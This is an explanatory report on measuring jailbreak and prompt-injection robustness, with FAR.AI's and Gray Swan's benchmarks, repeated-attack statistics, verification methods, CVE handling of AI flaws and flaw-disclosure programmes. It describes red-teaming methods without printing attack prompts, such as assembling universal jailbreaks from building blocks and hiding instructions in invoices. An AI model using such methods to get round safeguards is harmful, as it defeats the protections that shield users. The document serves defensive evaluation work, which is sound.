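With FAR.AI's error rates, a measured attack success rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of about 64%. A measured rate of 2.3% corresponds to a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would produce it. An unchecked automated judge is therefore least useful for the models that best resist attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and had a panel of three judge models recheck every apparent success. This catches false alarms but not successful attacks that the first judge missed.

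Models comply with some harmful requests even without an attack. Timm and colleagues sent the models each harmful request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 most technical requests, while Claude Fable 5 complied with none. The benchmark in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* measures this baseline compliance by the same criteria as compliance under attack, so testers can see how much the attacks increase it.

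### One try and many tries

The success rate for single tries does not determine how often an attacker will succeed with repeated tries. Suppose a test has many cases, each a different task for the attacker, and 2% of single tries succeed. If each independent try has a 2% chance of success in every case, at least one of 15 tries will succeed in about 26% of cases (1 − 0.98¹⁵). If the attack always succeeds in 2% of cases and never succeeds in the others, 15 tries will still succeed in only 2% of cases.

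In general, if case i falls with probability pᵢ on each independent try, and there are m cases, the share that falls within k tries is:

S(k) = (1/m) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The highest value S(k) can take is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the average one-try rate. The more the one-try rate varies between cases, the further S(k) falls below that value.

If the attacker makes 15 different attempts instead of repeating one, each attack may work on cases where the others fail. In the extreme, no two attacks succeed on the same case, so an average success rate of 2% per attack adds up to 30% of cases. Anyone reporting "success within 15 attempts" should therefore state whether the attempts were repeats.

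For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attacks. Starting from 4.7% on one try, it predicts 38% within ten tries and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. A mixture of two kinds of case fits much better. If each try has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the other 37%, the formula gives 34% within ten tries and 63% within 100.

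The fit does not prove that 37% of the cases are safe. If each of them had a one in 10,000 chance of being broken per try, 100 tries would raise the total success rate by only about 0.4 percentage points, too little to notice, but 10,000 tries would raise it to about 86%. An attacker with an automated script can easily make that many tries unless something stops them.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the system around the model as well as on the attacker's patience. Suppose a hidden instruction gets an invoice approved 2% of the time. If tries are independent and the supplier can keep sending invoices indefinitely, the supplier eventually succeeds. But if the company notices half of the failed attempts and drops the supplier at once, the supplier's chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5), or about 4%, even though the model is no more robust than before.

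### Two current measurements

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures indirect prompt injection by the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these as 15 different attacks. The lowest rates in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* are 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was far higher for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both of these models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

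These figures do not determine the one-try rate. If 2.3% of cases fail within 15 attacks, the average success rate per attack could be anywhere from 0.15%, if only one attack succeeds on each of those cases, to 2.3%, if all 15 attacks succeed on the same cases.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes both rates that Anthropic published for earlier models on a Gray Swan benchmark. The attack success rate rose from 0.5% on one attempt to 5.5% within 15 for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 0.2% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Even allowing for rounding, both 15-attempt rates are lower than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.2% figure would underestimate the success rate of an attacker who can try 15 times by a factor of ten.

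FAR.AI instead measures the cost of finding a jailbreak that an attacker can reuse. Its leaderboard, published in July 2026, covers five threat areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testers wrote or collected 72 harmful requests for each area. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

The testers randomly combined 67 known building blocks into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced specialist put together another 500. Testing every attack on every request would have taken too many runs, so the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on 24 new requests in that area. If it succeeded on half of the 24, they tried it on all 72.

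| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 specialist attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |

All four developers have since released newer models, but the figures still show how much the attacker's skill matters. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the specialist's.

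The $58 and $278 are simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what a single buyer of attempts would pay to find one and confirm that it is reliable:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The modelled attacker tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. The correction raises the estimated cost when the successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea, because there are then fewer distinct ones to find. In the areas where any were found, the estimated cost of a jailbreak is $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the eight-request test pays up to about ten times as much.

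The two measures can differ widely. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber area at $24, while the second measure gives $206. All these figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay.

If the automated judge misses 23.6% of successes evenly, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of the requests to reach the 75% score that counts as universal. In biology the judge missed a third, so on the same assumption even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% and never count as universal. The method found no universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it found ten in the older Grok 4.3, so the misses cannot fall evenly. Both newer systems also blocked more than 80% of the plain biology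 requests before the model could answer. Better protection is therefore a likely explanation for their zero counts, though the judge's misses mean the true counts may be higher.

### Zero successes in 1,000 attacks

The bound for a run without failures also applies to attacks. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks drawn the same way would succeed. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The clean result on Claude Fable 5 is therefore compatible with hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks in the pool that FAR.AI sampled.

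The $14,200 floor is derived from the same bound. It is the same for every model and area where the search found nothing, because it reflects how much FAR.AI tested more than how strong the safeguards are. A longer unsuccessful search would have produced a higher floor. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, but the bound applies to the average cost of a random search, so a single attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of attacks work, a random search has a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 attempts.

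None of this limits an adaptive attacker, who studies the system's responses and adjusts. The signature model from the first section is an extreme example, because an attacker who knows its weights can change the answer on the first try by shifting every pixel by 0.01. A tester who shifts each pixel up or down by that amount at random has less than a one in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of changing the answer.

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of the first version of its standard. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier work in which such attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. In Davies' talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that its testers broke every system they tried. Over six months, the time they needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, an improvement in defence that a 100% success rate doesn't reflect.

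A report that no attacks succeeded also needs to give the sample size. Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to title its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers would try, the result would support an attack success rate of at most 2.3%.

### Flaws nobody has found yet

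When some attacks succeed, testers can estimate how likely the next attack is to reveal something new. The method comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 as a way to estimate what share of a population belongs to species missing from a sample. Marcel Böhme proposed it for automated software testing in 2018.

Let N be the number of attempts and f₁ the number of flaw types that testers have seen exactly once. Then:

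chance that the next attempt finds a new type ≈ f₁ / N

We can see why by treating each attempt as if it came after all the others. It would have been a discovery if it exposed a flaw that no other attempt exposed, which is true of f₁ of the N attempts.

Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts on the invoice assistant. Forty succeed, and the testers sort them into 12 types of flaw, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that another attempt finds a new type is 5/2,000, or 0.25%, so about one attempt in 400 should find one. Among successful attempts, the estimate is 5/40, so roughly one success in eight should reveal a new type. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five single sightings, and a repeat of the whole exercise could easily produce one or nine.

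The 0.25% is a probability, not a count of flaws. It could come from one undiscovered flaw that attackers hit once in 400 tries, or from a thousand flaws that are each hit once in 400,000 tries. It also doesn't measure how much damage a new flaw could do. If the testers find nothing, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, which is too optimistic, so the 3/N bound is the better guide in that case.

The argument also requires all attempts to come independently from the same source. Human testers break this condition when they copy each other's successes, because most types soon appear twice and the estimate is too low. A bonus for novelty has the opposite effect, since testers then avoid repeats. In the Gray Swan competition, people could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Successes kept pace with attempts throughout, but that count includes repeats, so it can't be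 used to estimate new flaws.

The number of attack types seen only once also depends on how the tester sorts attacks. It will be high if each successful wording counts as its own type, and zero if every attack is filed under "prompt injection". As with failure testing, the count starts over whenever the assistant is repaired.

### Guarantees against small changes

Testing tries only a sample of the possible attacks, but for some kinds of attack a proof can cover them all. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for small changes to an image. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the method's standard guarantee in 2019.

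The method replaces a model with a vote. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the vote. If a share p of all noisy copies gives the winning answer, and p is above one half, no change smaller than R can overturn the result:

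R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. R is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

We can check the formula on the signature model. Let σ be 0.25. With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the noise in the total also has a standard deviation of 0.25. The test photograph's total of +0.5 is two standard deviations above zero, so the model still classifies about 97.7% of the noisy copies as "signed". Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, so R is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Changing every pixel by 0.005 gives a distance of exactly 0.5, which matches the limit derived directly from the weights in the first section.

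The formula matches the signature model's true safe distance because that model divides all possible images with a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues showed that, for a given p, a model of this kind is the easiest to overturn. The formula assumes this worst case for every model, so the true safe distance for other models may be larger. The operator can apply the formula using only the model's answers, without access to its weights.

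In practice the operator has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If 9,772 of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "signed", the lower 95% confidence bound on p is about 97.5%, and R shrinks to about 0.49. Adding more copies raises R only slowly. Even if every copy is classified as "signed", R at this noise level is at most 0.86 with 10,000 copies and about 1.0 with 100,000.

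The guarantee requires 10,000 runs of the model for a single photograph, and it lowers accuracy because noise hides detail. More noise allows a larger guaranteed distance R but hides more detail. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in such an image, would shift each value by about a third of one brightness step on an ordinary screen.

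Formal verification aims for a proof without sampling. A simple verifier starts with the range of possible inputs and works out the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. If the final range lies entirely on the "signed" side, no input in the starting range can change the answer. The calculation is fast, but the ranges it produces are often wider than the true ones. Suppose two neurons both output x + 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5. The result is always 0.5. But for x between −1 and 1, a verifier that tracks each neuron separately finds only that each output lies between 0 and 2, so it calculates a range of −1.5 to 2.5 for the result and cannot prove that the result is positive.

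An exact verifier avoids this by treating each neuron's on and off states as separate cases. At worst, k undecided neurons give 2ᵏ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, but good tools rule out most of them early. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used an exact verifier to prove properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is one reason verification is hard to scale to large networks. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also may not hold on the computer that runs the network, because the computer rounds numbers.

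For a language model, the harder problem is deciding what to prove. Small changes to a photograph should not affect the model's answer, but a one-character change to an invoice, from "€1,000" to "€9,000", should affect it. An attacker who can write whole sentences also isn't limited to small changes.

Researchers have found guarantees for narrower kinds of text attack. In a method from Aounon Kumar and colleagues (2023), a filter checks a request and shortened versions of it, with up to a fixed number of words removed from the end. If the filter recognises a harmful request by itself, it will also catch that request with up to that many words added at the end, because one of the texts it checks is the original request. The guarantee depends on how well the filter recognises harmful requests, and every additional check can raise a false alarm. With 20 shortened versions, a filter that wrongly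 blocks 1% of harmless texts would block about 19% of harmless requests if its errors were independent.

### Can a fixed set of guardrails stop every attack?

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that keep an AI system within a policy. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced it as a mathematical proof that some prompt can always get an AI system to break its rules.

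The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns how far a text can be compressed. A short program can print a million copies of the letter A, but most long texts can't be printed by a program much shorter than the text itself.

Vassilev assumes that prompts can be of any length. He shows that the policy then forbids infinitely many of them, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. He next considers the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. If a checker could verify a proof of it for one of them, a program could search through all forbidden prompts and proofs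 and print the first prompt with a valid proof. This program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that was proven to have no program of n bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists for large n.

With suitable assumptions about the checker, that argument is valid, but its conclusion is about compression. Vassilev infers from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which doesn't follow. A guardrail has to recognise that a prompt is forbidden, not prove that it has no short program. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "refund", a simple text search catches them all, even though there are infinitely many and nobody can prove how far some of them compress.

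The proof relies on a perfect detector, because its search program goes through every forbidden prompt and must therefore identify which prompts are forbidden. Where such a detector is possible, it could also serve as a guardrail, though perhaps a very slow one.

Vassilev adds a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of prompts is then finite, so in principle a table could list the right decision for each. He is correct that no one could build or test such a table, but that is a limit on resources, not a consequence of Gödel's theorem. In one branch of this proof, the statement that is meant to be true but unprovable is false, so the checker's failure to prove it shows nothing.

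*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether a computer may run a program written by an AI agent. It shows that if "dangerous" depends on what programs do, and some programs are dangerous while others are not, no algorithm can block all the dangerous ones and allow all the rest. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones. The impossibility result applies only to agents that may submit any program they like.

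An agent with only a few permitted actions can have firmer limits. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for using ordinary code to enforce requirements that are precise enough to be coded, and finds that simple means can enforce many of them without making the agent less useful. In the invoice example, the payment program could refuse any bank account that is not on the approved list. With this finite guardrail, no prompt can get money sent to an unlisted account, provided that the program never reads the invoice text and the assistant cannot edit the list.

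Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on his theorem, is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails regularly and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford, and FAR.AI's dollar figures are an attempt to measure roughly that cost. The record of broken systems is reason enough to follow this advice for any model that reads text from strangers. The approved list cannot stop a supplier on it from persuading the assistant to pay for goods that never arrived, so the company still needs to measure how often that attack succeeds.

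## What counts as a vulnerability in a model, and how it is recorded

Suppose testers of the hypothetical invoice assistant find a hidden instruction that gets an invoice approved in 2% of tries. Other companies use the same assistant, so they and the vendor need to know. The software industry has had a system for sharing such discoveries for decades, but it assumes that a given version of a product either has a flaw or doesn't.

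### How software makers handle an ordinary flaw

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) divides vulnerability management into six stages: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. After someone discovers and reports a flaw, staff at intake check the report and decide how urgent it is. In analysis, they look for the cause and a remedy. Coordination means informing everyone who has to act, usually before the flaw is publicly disclosed. In the response stage, organisations that use the software install the repair or limit the damage in another way.

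A researcher who goes by the name joaxcar found a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The researcher reported it through GitLab's reward programme on the website HackerOne. GitLab reserved an identifier for the flaw in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025. These are its main entries, from CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the public database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre:

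| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2024-3303 |
| Product | GitLab EE |
| Affected versions | 16.0 until 17.6.5, 17.7 until 17.7.4, 17.8 until 17.8.2 |
| Flaw | An attacker can extract the contents of a private issue (a discussion thread) by prompt injection |
| Weakness class | CWE-1427 |
| Severity | 6.4 out of 10, medium |
| Remedy | Upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later |

The identifier gives everyone the same name for the same flaw. If a scanner finds GitLab 17.6.4 on a company's server, it can look up that version and list CVE-2024-3303 among the server's problems. Identifiers also affect which flaws get fixed. The US National Vulnerability Database includes only flaws that have one, and Spring and colleagues explain that federal agencies usually take an order to patch all "known" vulnerabilities to mean those in the database.

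MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, leads the CVE programme and authorises others, including software makers such as GitLab, to assign identifiers. The programme added 48,171 identifiers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

CWE-1427 is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of types of mistakes. It covers products whose prompts include outside text that the language model can't distinguish from the developer's instructions. Many flaws can belong to one CWE class, and a CVE identifier names a particular flaw. The programming tool Windsurf has a record under CWE-1427 because an attacker could hide instructions in a file name.

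GitLab's record contains no attack success rate and doesn't name the language model. It lists version 17.6.4 as affected and 17.6.5 as repaired. That is accurate if GitLab changed ordinary code, for example to stop the model from reading private issues on an attacker's behalf. If GitLab only reworded the prompt or switched to another model, the attack might still work, but less often. A customer can't tell from the record which change GitLab made.

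### If algorithms and models had CVE identifiers

Spring and colleagues examined what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Their first case was gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training a neural network, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, had published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers that the attackers choose. The note had an internal number but no CVE identifier.

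The second case was two trained object-detection models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Other researchers had printed a pattern on a T-shirt that stopped both models from detecting the person wearing it.

Assigning vulnerability identifiers to flaws in machine-learned systems would change little about how people discover them, since academics had already published over 1,900 papers on attacking such systems. The number of identifiers would depend on whether they were assigned to training algorithms or to trained models. Flaws share an identifier if nobody can repair them separately, so if identifiers were assigned to algorithms, every product trained by gradient descent would share one. Assigning them to models would require many more. As of 2020, an attacker who knew how a model was defended could defeat it, so every released system would have an open identifier.

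Incoming vulnerability reports would be harder to handle because the same algorithm can sort holiday photos or steer a car. If staff had to judge urgency by the worst reasonable case, they would rate nearly every report as critical.

During analysis, a company first has to find out whether it uses the flawed component. Companies already struggle to list the ordinary code libraries in their products, and vendors may treat their choice of algorithm as a trade secret. Nobody knew how to remove the cause of either flaw, but analysts could at least suggest specific precautions for a particular model. For example, a site that relies on a detector to spot people could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed T-shirt.

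Coordination would fail at first, because there is no list of which products contain which algorithms or models. Researchers might also stop sharing their models if they thought an identifier would hurt their reputation. Disclosure customs would conflict too, because security researchers usually give a software maker time to prepare a fix, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to publish an attack without warning anyone.

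In the response stage, scanners would seldom detect the flaw and customers would have no patch to install. Customers could restrict who can send inputs to the system, or decide whether using it is worth the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects this situation to remain common, since patches for learned systems often fix only part of the flaw and can reduce performance. It recommends that disclosures explain how to limit the damage and address users as well as vendors.

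Spring and colleagues also checked the note on gradient descent against the CVE programme's rules at the time and found that it qualified for an identifier. Under one rule, an issue should count as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy. They suggested that the policy could set acceptable error rates, which an attacker would exceed by feeding the system inputs that are otherwise rare. Several people at CERT/CC still opposed an identifier and preferred a CWE class. Their reasons were that nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for repairing it, and that many organisations have a deadline for repairing every flaw with an identifier. The paper made no final recommendation.

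MITRE has since added several AI classes to CWE, including CWE-1427 and CWE-1426. PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework* describes CWE-1426, which covers products that don't properly check a generative model's output.

### Does the identifier belong to the model or the application?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sets two conditions for giving a model a CVE identifier. The model must have failed at its intended task in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model. NVIDIA finds that attacks almost never meet either condition, because most of them rely on inference, the ordinary use of a trained model on an input. If an attacker copies a model by sending it a huge number of queries, the model has only given its normal answers, and the application should have limited the queries. Malicious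 code in a model file runs because the program that loads the file allows it.

NVIDIA compares these attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the developer has to fix the web application. Poisoning may be an exception. In this attack, someone adds examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are a specific file that users can identify and delete. Even for poisoning, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from would often work better than assigning an identifier.

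NVIDIA's approach suits the GitLab flaw, which customers could remove by upgrading the application. The comparison with SQL injection is weaker. A web developer can prevent SQL injection by sending data to the database separately from commands. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to make a language model keep data and commands apart, so an application developer may be unable to fix the problem completely.

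Models also differ so much in how vulnerable they are that an identifier for one would not merely restate a problem they all share. In Gray Swan's tests, a series of 15 prompt injections seldom broke the best models but nearly always broke NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Repairing a model can also resolve a CVE. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by improving the machine-learning models, though the identifier belonged to a product, as NVIDIA would want.

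The case for identifiers is that people don't track, share or repair flaws that lack them. The security company Zafran argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that the lack of an identifier delays repairs. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute says she thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, and that people often report a flaw to one vendor when others have the same weakness. CERT/CC can warn all the affected vendors and issue CVE identifiers.

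An identifier is less useful if the vendor runs the model on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install. The CVE Board (2024), which oversees the programme, discussed the identifiers that Microsoft and Google already publish for cloud flaws that require no action from customers. A similar record for the invoice assistant would at least prompt the company to recheck payments approved before the repair.

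The CVE programme's AI working group, formed in August 2024, has been trying to define which AI flaws should receive identifiers. It surveyed opinion on specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the January minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, covering prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The board was still discussing how to publish the playbook and how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses.

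Since then the programme has also had to deal with the growing number of flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the subject in July, for which more than 700 people registered. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies can assign identifiers to flaws they discover in other makers' products. Neither the forum nor the pilot determines when a model's own behaviour counts as a vulnerability.

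### Flaws as broken claims

Another approach is to compare the system's behaviour with its developer's claims. A flaw is then a departure from the documentation that the evidence shows to be systematic rather than random. This definition suits probabilistic systems because it allows for an accepted error rate. It also covers failures that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot that invents court cases for a lawyer.

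Suppose the invoice assistant's documentation states a wrong-approval rate of at most 0.1%, and a customer checks 1,000 randomly chosen invoices. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of two or more wrong approvals, an 8% chance of three or more and a 1.9% chance of four or more. At the usual 5% threshold, the customer would therefore need at least four wrong approvals to support a flaw report. Here the customer needs evidence that the claim is false, whereas in the earlier calculations the company wanted evidence that it was true. Two wrong approvals in 1,000 would not be good evidence for either conclusion.

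The reporter must also say how many things they tried. Someone who tests 20 kinds of invoice, 1,000 of each, has about a 32% chance of seeing four or more errors in at least one kind, even if the true error rate is 0.1% for every kind. Testing a fresh sample of the kind with excess errors would show whether the excess is real. For attacks, the documentation has to state a success rate for a given attacker and number of tries so that there is a claim to test.

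*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a large trial of flaw reporting at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and answers. The organisers deliberately wrote documentation that the system could not live up to. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports. A panel from the institute and its safety partner judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

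The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. Many participants had submitted a single prompt that produced a harmful answer. That would prove an ordinary software vulnerability, but for a system that everyone expects to fail sometimes, one harmful answer shows only that the failure rate isn't zero.

During the first day, the panel introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts and offered $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, the panel stopped paying for single prompts at the end of the day. The changes frustrated one security engineer, who relied heavily on jailbreaks. He then collected systematic evidence and earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

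The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the panel only the failures. But it didn't let them label each answer as harmful or harmless, and the panel sometimes found that a report's data contradicted its argument. Each report was a scientific claim that needed its own small peer review. Reviewing some reports required knowledge of law or chemistry. For others, the panel had to decide whether an answer was harmful at all, which could depend on the user's purpose or on local law and custom.

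It was also hard to tell which component had failed. When WildGuard flagged a request, the organisers' software sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. A fixed refusal would have been safer, but the panel did not realise that this setup made jailbreaks easier until it was handling reports. By NVIDIA's reasoning, this was a flaw in the application rather than the model, but participants could not tell the difference because they could not see the setup.

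The documentation for OLMo promised support for all common uses. A policy researcher showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and the panel added a statement that the model was not meant for this. That removed the contradiction without changing the model. The weakness of a definition based on claims is that a developer that promises little will have few flaws, and can close a report by withdrawing the promise. The withdrawal still gives buyers useful information. The invoice company can also protect itself by writing the 0.1% limit into its contract, so the vendor can't remove it later.

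McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers list the uses they support, treat all others as unsupported, and continue to rule out uses that turn out to be unsafe. They argue that developers who can't judge flaw reports in a specialist field should consider excluding use in that field.

### Where researchers can report flaws

Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI developers, and better infrastructure for sharing reports, and they developed these proposals in a 2025 paper. Several of them later built a reporting system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and found that only three allow anonymous reports and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but few have standard fields for identifying the model beyond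 its name. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know the version, the mode and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form with six required questions. It produces one machine-readable report that the user can send to several developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. The form accepts every kind of flaw, so users don't have to decide whether a problem is a vulnerability before reporting it. A demonstration version went online on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations so far.

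*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks as of August. Both pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, through programmes that researchers must be accepted into. Researchers must also sign a confidentiality agreement that covers even repaired flaws. A buyer who sees no published jailbreaks of this kind can't tell whether researchers found none or agreed not to publish them.

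Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended over its cyber capabilities.

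Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and that users cannot describe a jailbreak method through the buttons. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

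Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so both have an interest in more open programmes. They accept that early publication would help attackers, and they would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Their main proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected developer at once and help finders publish after a limited delay. It would also publish how often researchers find jailbreaks in each model and how long repairs take.

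## Scoring the severity of a flaw

A company that receives more flaw reports than it can handle has to decide which to deal with first. For ordinary software it usually starts with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The 6.4 in GitLab's record is a CVSS score.

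### How CVSS produces a number

The assessor answers a short list of questions about the flaw, each with a few permitted answers. Some questions concern the attack: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. The others concern the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), meaning whether the attacker can read data, change it or stop the system from working. In version 3.1, every answer has a fixed weight. If the damage stays within one system, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal:

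exploitability = 8.22 × location × complexity × privileges × interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

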